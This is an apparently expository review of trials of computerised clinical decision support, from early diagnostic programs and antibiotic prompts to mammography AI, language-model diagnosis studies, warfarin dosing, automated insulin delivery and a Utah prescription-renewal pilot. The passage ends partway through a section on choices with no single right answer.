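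The queries show what doctors wondered about, which can differ from what they got wrong. A doctor who is confident that a patient has reflux has no reason to look anything up, even if the patient is having a heart attack. A database of research papers is also better suited to finding out which drug works than what is wrong with one patient. Low demand could still explain why doctors don't open a diagnostic program. Kouri, Yamada and colleagues (2022), in *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?*, suggest that low use may be one reason these systems so often fail to change care. If so, showing the diagnosis automatically might help, and the trials would provide little evidence about whether doctors benefit once they see it.

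### Recommendations against assessments

Kawamoto and colleagues (2005), in *Improving clinical practice using clinical decision support systems*, identified four features that independently predicted a system's success. The system gave advice automatically as part of normal work, gave it at the time and place of the decision, used a computer to produce it, and offered a recommendation rather than only an assessment.

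The last of these features is the closest thing in the reviews to a direct comparison of front-end and back-end support, and the result favours recommending. Systems that recommended an action, such as prescribing an antidepressant, were more likely to change practice than systems that only gave an assessment, such as identifying the patient as depressed. But this compares different trials of different systems, and success was usually measured by whether people took an action, which naming the action would obviously encourage. Counting changes in practice also does not separate right recommendations from wrong ones, and wrong recommendations caused the harm in several of the laboratory experiments.

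### The McMaster reviews of 2011

In *Effects of computerized clinical decision support systems on practitioner performance*, Haynes and Wilczynski (2010) set out the plan for a new series of reviews at McMaster, divided into six areas of care, with diagnosis no longer a separate class. The reviewers searched for trials up to January 2010, accepted only randomized ones, and gave priority to each trial's primary outcome. They kept the rule that half the relevant outcomes had to improve.

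Sahota and colleagues covered acute care. *Can computerized clinical decision support systems improve practitioners' diagnostic test ordering behavior?* (Roshanov, You and colleagues, 2011) covered advice about which tests to order and left out programs that suggest a diagnosis without recommending a test. Both reviews divided their trials by function.

| Area | Function of the aid | Trials with improved performance |
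|---|---|---|
| Acute care | Alerts and reminders | 9 of 11 (82 per cent) |
| Acute care | Guidelines for managing a condition | 3 of 8 (38 per cent) |
| Acute care | Drug dosing | 9 of 14 (64 per cent) |
| Acute care | Diagnosis | 2 of 3 (67 per cent) |
| Ordering tests | To reach a diagnosis | 5 of 6 (83 per cent) |
| Ordering tests | To monitor a treatment | 5 of 8 (63 per cent) |
| Ordering tests | To monitor a disease | 6 of 17 (35 per cent) |

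In acute care, alerts and guideline-based advice both concern what to do, but the gap between their success rates is larger than the gap between reminders and diagnostic aids in the 2005 review. A short alert about one overlooked step seems to change practice more easily than advice on managing a whole condition. Advice on ordering diagnostic tests supports diagnosis rather than the choice of action, yet it did as well as alerts when researchers judged it, like a reminder, by whether the doctor ordered the test. Reminders to monitor a chronic disease usually failed, so presenting advice as a reminder does not guarantee success. These groups are small, and some trials appear in both reviews, but the pattern suggests that the difficulty of the task and the choice of measure matter more than which half of the decision the aid supports.

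The two successes for diagnosis in acute care fit that label only loosely. One system led doctors to order more tests for feverish children, and the other led surgeons to record more diagnoses per patient, but neither result shows that more of the diagnoses were right.

Two more reviews in the series covered drugs. *Computerized clinical decision support systems for therapeutic drug monitoring and dosing* (Nieuwlaat, Connolly and colleagues, 2011) found improved performance in 18 of 30 trials and improved patient outcomes in 4 of 19. *Computerized clinical decision support systems for drug prescribing and management* (Hemens, Holbrook and colleagues, 2011) found improved performance in 37 of 59 trials and improved patient outcomes in 6 of 29. The success rates for performance were therefore 60 and 63 per cent, close to the 2005 figure of 66 per cent. In acute care, patient outcomes improved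 in 3 of 20 trials, and all three tested dosing aids. Dosing aids have an advantage here because some of the patient outcomes they affect, such as blood sugar, respond directly and quickly to the dose, whereas a better diagnosis can help a patient only if somebody then chooses and carries out a treatment.

### How large the improvements are

Bright, Wong and colleagues (2012), in *Effect of clinical decision-support systems*, pooled effect sizes instead of only counting successes. They found improvements in preventive care, test ordering and prescribing, but diagnosis was not one of the groups they pooled.

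The average improvements are modest. Roshanov and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which computer reminders raised doctors' adherence to advice on ordering tests by a median of 3.8 percentage points. In 2020 Janice Kwan and colleagues pooled 122 studies of decision support of all kinds. According to *Computerized decision support for antimicrobial prescribing*, the systems in those studies raised the share of patients who received the desired care by 5.8 percentage points, with wide variation between studies. At that rate, doctors would have to use a system for about 17 patients (1 / 0.058) for one more to receive the desired care.

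## Trials of aids that support diagnosis

The reviews of medical trials contain little evidence about diagnosis, because few of the trials they pooled tested diagnostic aids and Garg and colleagues excluded software that analyses images. Studies of single aids show that, since the 1970s, diagnostic software working alone has sometimes been more accurate than doctors, but doctors who consult it have usually improved by much less. Few studies have followed real patients to see whether they fare better, and the largest of these is on breast screening.

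### Abdominal pain in Leeds

De Dombal, Leaper and colleagues (1972), in *Computer-aided Diagnosis of Acute Abdominal Pain*, tested a program that estimated how likely each common cause of sudden abdominal pain was. Doctors at a hospital in Leeds, England, examined the patient and recorded the findings, and the program combined them. For each disease, it multiplied the share of patients who have the disease by the share of those patients who show each finding:

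score = P(disease) × P(finding 1 | disease) × P(finding 2 | disease) × …

A disease's probability is its score divided by the total for all the diseases. Suppose 30 per cent of patients have appendicitis and 70 per cent have harmless pain. The pain moves to the lower right side in 60 per cent of appendicitis cases and 10 per cent of harmless ones, and the abdomen is rigid in 70 per cent and 20 per cent respectively. A patient with both findings scores 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.126 for appendicitis and 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.014 for harmless pain. The probability of appendicitis is therefore 0.126 / 0.140, or 90 per cent.

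The multiplication assumes that, among patients with the same disease, one finding is equally common whether or not the patient has another finding. Szolovits and Pauker, looking back at early diagnostic programs in *Categorical and Probabilistic Reasoning in Medicine Revisited*, call that assumption clearly wrong. But they had thought it impractical to estimate how common each combination of findings is in each disease, since just twenty yes-or-no findings have over a million possible combinations (2²⁰).

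The Leeds program did well despite this. Among 304 patients, its diagnosis was correct for 91.8 per cent, compared with 79.6 per cent for the most senior doctor who saw each patient. As with Einhorn's pathologists, doctors gathered the cues and a formula combined them better than they did. The doctors could also learn from the program. During the first five months of its use in Leeds, their unaided accuracy rose from 73 to 84 per cent, and it fell back towards its old level once the computer's feedback stopped.

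Adams, Chan and colleagues (1986), in *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, then studied the program in eight centres, with more than 250 doctors and 16,737 patients. They compared results before and after the computers arrived. The accuracy of doctors' initial diagnoses rose from 45.6 to 65.3 per cent, operations in which surgeons found nothing wrong fell by almost half, and deaths fell by 22 per cent. Few studies of diagnostic aids have reported such large benefits to patients. But Adams and colleagues did not assign patients at random, so other changes over time could have contributed. The program also came with standard forms for recording symptoms and with feedback on past diagnoses, either of which might have helped without a computer.

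### Why doctors resisted programs that took over the diagnosis

The Leeds program handled one complaint, whereas INTERNIST, an American program of the 1970s, was designed to cover all of internal medicine. It matched a patient's findings to stored profiles of diseases and ranked the candidates. Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits (1987), in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, asked why the promised revolution had not occurred. Few if any programs of this kind were then actively advising doctors. The doctor was supposed to enter the findings and wait for a diagnosis. Randolph Miller, one of INTERNIST's creators, and his colleague Fred Masarie later called this the "Greek Oracle" model.

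Doctors had good reasons to resist programs that matched a patient's findings to disease profiles. They remained responsible for the patient, yet the programs could not explain how they had ranked the possible diagnoses. Schwartz and colleagues thought it unreasonable to expect a doctor to rely on a consultant that could not justify its conclusions. Doctors also needed to check those conclusions, because the programs performed poorly when a disease had progressed, when earlier treatment had altered its signs, or when one disease changed the appearance of another.

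The programs also took a lot of work to use, and doctors seldom felt they needed the help. *Assessment of the potential impact of a reminder system* (Ramnarayan, Roberts and colleagues, 2006) reports that entering a case in a program's own vocabulary often took more than 15 minutes and produced 20 or 30 possible diagnoses. Designers had intended the programs for baffling cases, which are rare, and let doctors decide when to consult them. But Ramnarayan and colleagues also cite evidence that doctors underestimate how often they need help, and that the cases they find difficult are not reliably the ones they get wrong.

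Electronic records and language models have since removed much of the typing. But the problem of responsibility remains whenever a doctor must answer for a diagnosis she did not reach and cannot check. Schwartz and colleagues proposed more modest uses for the technology, such as listing possibilities the doctor might have overlooked or commenting on a diagnosis she had already made.

### Programs that suggest possibilities

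Most early evaluations tested the software without doctors. *Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems* (Berner, Webster and colleagues, 1994) tested four commercial programs on 105 difficult cases that ten experts had written from real patients' records. The programs listed the correct diagnosis in 52 to 71 per cent of cases, depending on the program, and none was best on every measure.

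Friedman, Elstein and Wolf (1999), in *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation*, tested the effects of using two diagnostic programs, ILIAD and Quick Medical Reference (QMR), the successor to INTERNIST. The 216 participants at three American medical centres were experienced physicians, senior residents and final-year medical students, in equal numbers. Each worked through 9 of 36 difficult cases, listing likely diagnoses first without a program and then with one.

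Participants listed the correct diagnosis in 39.5 per cent of cases before they consulted a program and 45.4 per cent afterwards. Consulting a program helped overall but also did considerable harm. Participants added the correct diagnosis in 232 cases (about 20 per cent of those where they had missed it) but dropped it in 117 (about 15 per cent of those where they had already listed it).

If both rates held for easier cases, we could calculate when a program would stop helping. Let *a* be the share of cases in which the doctor lists the correct diagnosis unaided. Gains and losses balance when

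0.198 × (1 − *a*) = 0.153 × *a*

which gives *a* = 0.56. A doctor who was right more often than that would do worse with the program. She would probably be slower to drop an obvious diagnosis, so the true balance point is likely to be higher. Still, the students in the study gained more than the residents and experienced physicians did. The benefit may also be smaller than it appears, because everyone considered each case twice and there was no group that took a second look without a program.

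Isabel, a web-based program for children's doctors, was developed in response to the failure of the oracle programs. The doctor typed a short description of the patient in ordinary words and received ten suggestions, not ranked by probability, as reminders of diagnoses she might have missed. Ramnarayan and colleagues tested it with 76 British paediatricians and medical students, who made 751 attempts at simulated cases ranging from common to unusual. Participants recorded their diagnoses, tests and treatments, saw Isabel's suggestions, and could then revise their answers. They could not reread the case, so a second look at it could not explain their revisions.

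Two senior paediatricians decided which diagnoses a doctor would have to consider to treat each child safely. An attempt counted as an error if the participant left out any of them. Participants attempted roughly ten cases each, and their average number of errors fell from 5.5 to 5.0 after they consulted Isabel, which took a median of one extra minute. Isabel reminded the participant of at least one important diagnosis in one attempt in eight, but some of those participants' lists must still have lacked another, since there was only about one fewer error for every twenty attempts.

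The benefit was limited partly because participants did not recognise good suggestions. In an earlier test, Isabel had listed the final diagnosis in 95 per cent of cases when one of its developers typed in the findings. In the simulated cases, one participant left out meningitis even though it was on Isabel's list. A list of possibilities leaves the diagnosis to the doctor, who still has to know which possibilities matter. An independent test is also desirable because one of the study's authors worked for the company that makes Isabel, and Garg and colleagues found an effect on developers' results.

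### Reading mammograms

Image reading suits software better than general diagnosis does, because the cues are already digital and nobody has to type them in. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a recent review of AI and clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, where researchers have tested AI in randomized trials.

In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial in Sweden tested whether software could replace much of the second reading. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard double reading or to reading aided by Transpara, a commercial AI system. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes Transpara's three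 roles.

Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, which determined how many radiologists read it. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, about 7 per cent of the total. Every 100 examinations therefore needed about 107 readings, instead of the 200 needed if two radiologists read each one. Transpara also marked suspicious areas on images with scores of 8 or more, and radiologists turned on the marks only after reading the image themselves. It flagged about the riskiest 1 per cent of examinations, and the researchers told radiologists to recall these women for more tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

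The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported this rate in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* after the follow-up was complete. The table combines their results with Hernström and colleagues' figures on cancers found and workload.

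| Result | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5 per cent | 73.8 per cent |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Screening with AI found 29 per cent more cancers with 44 per cent fewer readings, and almost the same number of women had a false alarm. The interval cancer rate was 12 per cent lower, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers had designed the trial to rule out an increase of 20 per cent or more. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates was 0.65 to 1.18, which narrowly rules out such an increase.

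The extra cancers found are harder to interpret. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but the rates in the table correspond to only about 11 fewer interval cancers (82 with AI and 93 without). Since the researchers assigned women at random, the two groups should have started with about the same number of cancers. Apart from chance, most of the extra ones must be cancers that a later screening would have found, in which case finding them early may save the woman's life, or cancers that would never have troubled her, in which case finding them exposes her to needless treatment.

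A harmless cancer raises sensitivity as much as a deadly one, because sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, or 338 / (338 + 82) for the AI group. The types of cancer found give some reassurance. Most of the extra ones were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and there was no increase in the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, which are the most likely to be harmless. However, the largest increase among invasive cancers was in the slowest-growing grade, from 67 to 100.

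MASAI is strong evidence for a whole way of organising screening, but not for front-end support alone. The trial cannot show how much of the gain came from the scores, the marks, the choice of one or two readers or the instruction to recall. Radiologists often departed from that instruction, recalling only 38.9 per cent of the women in the highest-risk group. They saw the risk scores before reading the images, and Hernström and colleagues intended the scores to influence their reading. Radiologists should look harder at an image when they know that cancer is more likely, and dismiss more doubtful shadows when they know that it is unlikely. The scheme deliberately uses people's tendency to be swayed by an aid, which helps as long as the scores are good.

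The result may not carry over to other software or other countries. All the sites used one AI system and one make of mammography machine, most of the 16 radiologists read over 5,000 examinations a year, and Swedish programmes already recall few women. The benefit also grew during the trial, perhaps because the radiologists learned to use and trust the software. AI-supported reading found about 20 per cent more cancers among the first 80,000 women and 29 per cent more over the whole trial.

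MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares it with version 2.1 on past mammograms from Norway. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1 per cent for version 1.7. For interval cancers, the share stayed at about 45 per cent. A newer version would therefore send more of the cancers that screening finds to two readers, but it might not flag many more of those that screening misses.

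### Language models and written cases

A large language model lets a doctor describe a patient in ordinary words and ask follow-up questions. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested whether this improves diagnosis. In late 2023 they randomly assigned 50 American physicians to work with or without GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March. Both groups could use their normal references. Each physician had an hour for up to six cases, which the researchers adapted from the 105 that Berner's experts wrote. Nobody has published these cases, so GPT-4 could not have learned their answers in training.

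Physicians listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, their final diagnosis and the next steps. Graders scored these answers without knowing which group they came from. The median score was 76 per cent for physicians with GPT-4 and 74 per cent for those without it. When the researchers gave the cases to GPT-4 without a physician, its median score was 92 per cent.

The two groups of physicians scored similarly, but a worthwhile benefit from GPT-4 remains possible, because the adjusted difference was 2 percentage points with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −4 to 8. The model's own score is less certain than it looks, because it comes from three runs on the same six cases. The scoring may also favour a model that fills in every box at length over a physician who writes only what she considers important.

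Even so, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored well below GPT-4 alone. One possible explanation is that the researchers used the model differently. They had refined their instructions over several attempts and gave it each whole case, while the physicians had no training in using it and could ask whatever they liked. Another is that the physicians may have given the model's answers too little weight, as Agarwal's radiologists did with an AI's estimates. Better instructions to the model would not help a physician who rejects a correct diagnosis.

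GPT-4 is now several generations old. Peter Brodeur and colleagues gave the same cases to o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024, and reported a median score of 97 per cent. A model's higher score when working alone does not show that doctors will do better with its help, but several later trials have found larger benefits for doctors than Goh and colleagues did.

In 2025 Daniel McDuff and colleagues at Google published a study that tested a language model the company had adapted for diagnosis, using 20 clinicians and 302 difficult cases from a medical journal. The clinicians' lists of ten possible diagnoses included the correct one in 51.7 per cent of cases with the model's help and 44.4 per cent with internet searches and other standard references. The model's own lists included it in 59.1 per cent.

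*From Tool to Teammate* (2025) followed up on Goh and colleagues' result, again using GPT-4 but with instructions for working with a doctor, such as comparing the doctor's assessment with its own and commenting on where they differed. In a randomized trial with 70 clinicians, those who worked this way scored 82 or 85 per cent, depending on whether the clinician or the AI gave an opinion first, compared with 75 per cent for those with conventional resources. Because the underlying model was the same, the improvement over the earlier trial probably came from how clinicians used it.

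Training may matter too. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave doctors in Pakistan 20 hours of teaching on how to use language models and judge their answers, then randomly assigned 58 of these doctors to work on written cases with or without GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Those with the model scored 71 per cent on average and those without it 43 per cent. Both groups had the training, so the trial doesn't show how much of the model's benefit depends on it. The doctors without the model also scored far lower than the Americans in Goh's trial, which left more room for improvement.

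### When the suggested diagnosis is wrong

These trials mostly used models that were right more often than the doctors. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023), tested good and bad advice separately. The study asked 457 American hospital clinicians, including physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, to read written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. They judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term narrowing of the airways. For some cases, they also saw an AI model's estimates for the three diagnoses.

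Some of these estimates came from a standard model, and others from models that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to predict pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over, or heart failure in anyone with a high body mass index. Half the clinicians also saw an explanation, which highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model. When the estimate was biased, the highlighted areas had no bearing on the diagnosis, so an alert clinician could have suspected a problem with the model.

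| AI estimate | Change in accuracy without an explanation | Change in accuracy with an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are from a baseline of 73 per cent without AI. Explanations did not reliably protect clinicians from the biased models. The last two figures differ by about 2 points, which is well within the range of chance. Many of the clinicians had not known that an AI model could be biased in this way, and a reader cannot tell from a coloured patch on an X-ray that the model is responding to the patient's age.

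The harm from a misleading estimate was about four times the benefit from a good one. If *w* is the share of cases with misleading estimates, the gains and losses from estimates shown without explanations balance when 2.9 × (1 − *w*) = 11.3 × *w*, so *w* is about 20 per cent. A hospital could therefore still benefit from a model that misled clinicians in fewer than one case in five, provided that every error is equally serious. But a biased model's errors would all affect the same kind of patient, such as the elderly, and an average would hide this.

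Limiting the software to diagnosis did not prevent it from doing harm in this experiment. Jabbour and colleagues did not test a treatment recommendation with the same biases, so their results cannot show whether one would have done more harm.

Training does not seem to remove the problem. In another trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors who had received the same 20 hours of teaching. The doctors had access to GPT-4o's advice on six cases, but could ignore it and consult other sources. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three of the cases. These doctors averaged 73 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for those who received the original advice.

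### From a written case to a patient

In all these language-model studies, somebody had questioned and examined the patient, ordered the tests and written up the relevant findings before the model started. For this reason, Goh and colleagues warn that GPT-4's high score does not justify letting it diagnose patients without a physician. In an emergency department, a doctor has to find out that the pain spreads to the patient's arm before she or a model can use that fact.

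Written cases also tend to be harder than ordinary ones, so the same improvement would reach fewer patients in a clinic. Take the gain of 5.9 percentage points in Friedman and colleagues' study. Suppose that one real patient in 20 is as puzzling as those cases, and that a correct diagnosis leads to a better outcome half the time. The share of all patients who benefit is then

0.059 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.0015

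or about one in 680. Even if the aid worked exactly as well as it did in the experiment, a trial with 244 patients in each group, the median size in Garg and colleagues' review, would probably not include a single patient whom it helped. Researchers can make such a trial more informative by enrolling only patients whose diagnosis is in doubt, or by making it very large. MASAI needed about 100,000 women because fewer than two in a thousand develop an interval cancer, and its published results do not yet show whether fewer women die of breast cancer.

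## Trials of aids that support treatment and other choices

An aid that helps to choose the treatment can improve a patient's health more directly than one that stops at the diagnosis. Researchers have tested treatment aids with widely varying authority, from prompts that a doctor can dismiss to pumps that give insulin without anyone's approval. The clearest successes involve narrow choices that people make repeatedly. However, most of these trials measured what doctors prescribed or how a blood reading changed, and few were large enough to detect an effect on deaths.

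### Prompts that suggest a different antibiotic

Doctors usually have to choose an antibiotic for pneumonia before the laboratory identifies the bacteria. Extended-spectrum antibiotics cover resistant bacteria that standard ones miss, but they can cause other infections and encourage further resistance. In *Stewardship Prompts to Improve Antibiotic Selection for Pneumonia*, Gohil, Septimus and colleagues (2024) cite estimates that about half of American inpatients with pneumonia receive these drugs unnecessarily. In the INSPIRE trial, they randomly assigned 59 community hospitals either to use computer prompts or to continue their routine efforts to limit antibiotics.

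The software acts only after a doctor has ordered an extended-spectrum drug and recorded pneumonia as the reason. It then estimates the patient's risk of having the bacteria that the drug is meant to cover, which are MRSA (a resistant staphylococcus) for vancomycin and *Pseudomonas* for cefepime. The estimates come from decision trees that the researchers built from the records of 199,903 past patients. A decision tree splits patients by one question after another, such as whether they have had a resistant infection before, until each group contains similar people. If 30 of 1,000 patients in a group had MRSA, the software gives a new patient in that group a risk of 3 per cent.

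When the risk is below 10 per cent, a prompt recommends a standard antibiotic, and the doctor can switch to it with one click or refuse. An expert panel chose the 10 per cent figure. Using it as a treatment threshold implies that an extended-spectrum drug does nine times as much good for a patient who needs it as harm to one who doesn't, since 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1. The prompt therefore applies one value judgement to every patient. Critics of automated recommendations object to this, but Gohil and colleagues see it as an advantage because doctors vary in how much risk they will tolerate.

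| Result | Hospitals with prompts | Routine hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Extended-spectrum use before the trial, per 1,000 patient days | 613.9 | 633.0 |
| Extended-spectrum use during the trial, per 1,000 patient days | 428.5 | 615.2 |
| Patients who received any extended-spectrum drug | 38.1 per cent | 50.1 per cent |
| Patients who later moved to intensive care | 6.7 per cent | 6.9 per cent |
| Patients who later needed a stronger antibiotic | 10.8 per cent | 11.9 per cent |
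| Average stay | 7.1 days | 6.8 days |

The first three rows cover the first three days in hospital, and a patient on two such drugs counts twice each day. After adjusting for the change in routine hospitals, the prompts and accompanying measures reduced use of the drugs by 28.4 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 22.2 to 34.1). Length of stay and time to intensive care did not differ significantly.

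When doctors saw a prompt, they switched drugs for only 591 of the 4,718 patients concerned, or 12.5 per cent. Those 591 were 2.6 per cent of all the patients in these hospitals, but the share of patients receiving extended-spectrum drugs differed by 12 percentage points between the two groups of hospitals. Most of the gap therefore arose because doctors ordered fewer of these drugs in the first place. They may have learned from earlier prompts, or from the teaching and feedback reports that the same hospitals received. The trial cannot separate these causes, although Gohil and colleagues point out that teaching and feedback usually take longer to work.

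The software also classed more than 96 per cent of patients as low-risk, so a rule recommending standard antibiotics for everyone would nearly always have given the same advice. The software's estimates probably did more to reassure doctors than to distinguish between patients. Fewer than 2 per cent of the low-risk patients turned out to have resistant bacteria, and the recorded estimate gave doctors some protection if they withheld a stronger drug that a patient later needed.

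The same team ran similar trials for other infections. *Improving Empiric Antibiotic Selection for Patients Hospitalized With Abdominal Infection* (2025) reports fewer extended-spectrum antibiotics without longer stays or more transfers to intensive care. For skin infections, CIDRAP's *Computerized stewardship alert tied to improved antibiotic prescribing for skin, abdominal infections* reports that use of the drugs fell by 21 to 33 per cent, but the safety result is less certain. The researchers found no evidence of inferiority, but the rate of transfer to intensive care was 14 per cent higher with prompts, with a confidence interval from no increase to 31 per cent.

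*Improving Empiric Antibiotic Selection for Patients With Cancer Hospitalized With Infection* (Gohil, Avery and colleagues, 2026) examined 36,861 patients with cancer from the four INSPIRE trials. Use of extended-spectrum antibiotics fell by 17 to 27 per cent among these patients, depending on the infection, even though doctors might be expected to reject such advice for people with weakened immune systems.

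### Software that calculates doses

Dosing programs go further than these prompts by calculating how much of a drug to give, although a doctor or nurse usually approves the dose. Many are for warfarin, which prevents blood clots. Patients differ greatly in how much warfarin they need, and too little can allow a stroke while too much can cause a fatal bleed.

A blood test called the international normalized ratio (INR) measures how slowly a patient's blood clots, and the target is usually between 2 and 3. The program compares the latest INR with the target, takes account of earlier doses and results, and proposes a new dose and a date for the next test. For example, if a patient taking 35 milligrams a week has an INR of 1.7, the program might propose raising the weekly dose to 38.5 milligrams and testing again in a week.

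Researchers usually judge the dosing by how much of the time patients spend in the target range. Because tests are days or weeks apart, they assume that the INR moves in a straight line from one to the next. If a patient's INR is 1.8 and then 2.4 twelve days later, it reaches 2.0 after

12 × (2.0 − 1.8) / (2.4 − 1.8) = 4 days

The patient was therefore in range for 8 of the 12 days, or 67 per cent of the time.

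In 2013 Florence Gillaizeau and colleagues reviewed 42 trials of computerised dosing advice for various drugs. Patients on anticoagulants (drugs that hinder clotting) reached the right dose sooner with the software and had fewer harmful clots, but they found no evidence that the software prevented deaths. In a trial published by Leon Poller and colleagues in 2008, either a computer or experienced staff chose anticoagulant doses for more than 13,000 patients at 32 clinics. The computer kept patients in the target range at least as well as the staff did. Patients whose doses were chosen by computer also had somewhat fewer bleeds and clots, but chance could explain that difference.

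Poller's clinics specialised in this work, which left little room for improvement. Software may help more where ordinary care is worse. *AI-WAR* reports that a neural network that calculates warfarin doses increased time in range. Under conventional management, the median patient was in range 48.7 per cent of the time, below the 65 per cent generally considered adequate. The study attributes this partly to doctors' lack of time to keep adjusting doses, a problem that software can relieve even if it chooses doses no better than a specialist would.

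### Insulin pumps that act without approval

People with type 1 diabetes make almost none of their own insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they must take it for life. Automated insulin delivery links a glucose sensor, an algorithm and a pump in a closed loop. The sensor sits under the skin and typically sends a reading every five minutes. The algorithm uses these readings and a record of the insulin already given to predict future glucose levels, then adjusts how much insulin the pump delivers.

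One common method, model predictive control, runs possible insulin doses through a mathematical model of the patient and selects those that should keep glucose closest to the target. It recalculates as new readings arrive, so it can correct earlier errors, though only slowly, because insulin acts for hours and cannot be removed once given. With a reading every five minutes, it can adjust the dose up to 288 times a day, far more than a patient or doctor could approve one by one.

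In many systems the patient still decides about insulin for meals, because glucose can rise after eating faster than insulin from a pump can lower it. The patient enters the amount of carbohydrate, and the device proposes a dose:

dose = carbohydrate / carbohydrate ratio + (glucose − target) / correction factor − insulin still active

Suppose a patient is about to eat 60 grams of carbohydrate. One unit of insulin covers 10 grams, or lowers her glucose by 2.5 millimoles per litre. Her glucose is 11, her target is 6, and one unit from an earlier dose is still active. The pump proposes 60 / 10 + (11 − 6) / 2.5 − 1 = 7 units, and she can change the figure before approving it. The pump makes small adjustments on its own but needs her approval for a large dose, where a mistake in counting carbohydrate could be dangerous. This follows the advice of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens to give automation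 less authority over riskier choices.

*New closed-loop insulin systems*, a review, describes a six-month trial of Control-IQ in 168 people with type 1 diabetes. Patients using the system increased their time in the target glucose range from 61 to 71 per cent, a gain of nearly two and a half hours a day. The comparison group stayed at 59 per cent. Patients using Control-IQ also spent less time with dangerously low glucose, so the improvement did not come from simply giving more insulin.

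The comparison group also had a pump and a glucose sensor, but decided on their own doses. Both groups therefore had front-end support, and the trial tested the effect of automating the choice and the action as well. Few medical trials isolate that effect so well. *Comparison Between Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery System (the Artificial Pancreas) and Sensor-Augmented Pump Therapy* made a similar comparison in 36 adults, each of whom used both arrangements for 12 days. Automation raised time in range from 61 to 69 per cent and reduced time below range from 3.5 to 1.6 per cent.

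The gains look larger in type 2 diabetes, in which the body responds poorly to insulin. In *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes*, Ali, Bilal and colleagues (2026) pooled 10 randomized trials with 786 adults and found that automation increased time in the target glucose range by 22 percentage points, or more than five hours a day. But the comparison groups received conventional insulin treatment, so some of the gain may come from better information about glucose.

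Some newer systems also cover meals, so users need no separate insulin dose for food. Daly, Boughton and colleagues (2023) tested one such app, CamAPS HX, in *Fully automated closed-loop insulin delivery in adults with type 2 diabetes*. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* describes a trial of the same app in 26 adults on dialysis. Their glucose was in the target range 52.8 per cent of the time with the app and 37.7 per cent with conventional treatment, when the researchers hid the sensor's readings from them.

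Patients still need to know how to manage without the algorithm. In the 12-day comparison, the automated system was running 90.2 per cent of the time, which left more than two hours a day without it. In the dialysis trial, one patient's glucose fell severely during the automated period, but while the algorithm was not working. A single case proves little, although researchers who worry about lost skills would expect this kind of failure.

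### Renewing a prescription without a doctor

A state pilot programme in Utah lets an AI chatbot from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions, a decision the law normally reserves for clinicians. When a patient requests a renewal, the chatbot checks a pharmacy database for a valid earlier prescription, asks about the patient's health, and either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers the patient to a doctor. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* (2026) reports that the programme covers 190 common drugs and excludes painkillers, injections and drugs for attention deficit disorder.

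Under the plan, doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each drug class, and the software would act alone after that. In July, Associated Press' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that doctors were reviewing every order during the initial phase and that the company expected to fully automate renewals soon. In March, eleven members of the state's medical licensing board had asked officials to halt the programme because drugs can have side effects or interact with other drugs.

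Doctronic told regulators that its AI matched doctors' treatment plans in 99.2 per cent of 500 urgent care cases. This is the company's own figure for a different task, and a plan that matches a doctor's can still be wrong. The 250 reviews are more relevant, but the AI could make no errors in them for a class of drugs and still have an error rate of about one in a hundred. If an error has probability *e* in each renewal, the chance of seeing none in 250 is (1 − *e*)²⁵⁰, which is 5 per cent when *e* is 1.2 per cent.

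Renewing a prescription is harder to automate than it looks. A doctor has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug, but the software has to detect when either is no longer right, for example because the patient's kidneys have begun to fail. Harm from a drug that should have been stopped may also take months to appear, and the program may never receive data on what happened to the patient, whereas an insulin algorithm receives another glucose reading in five minutes.

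### A language model and choices with no single right answer

Many treatment decisions are less routine than these. Suppose a scan of a hospital patient happens to show a two-centimetre lump in the lung. For the same likelihood of cancer, the doctor might arrange a biopsy at once if the patient is unlikely to come back, a further scan if he is reluctant to have a biopsy, or only repeated imaging if he has a short time to live.

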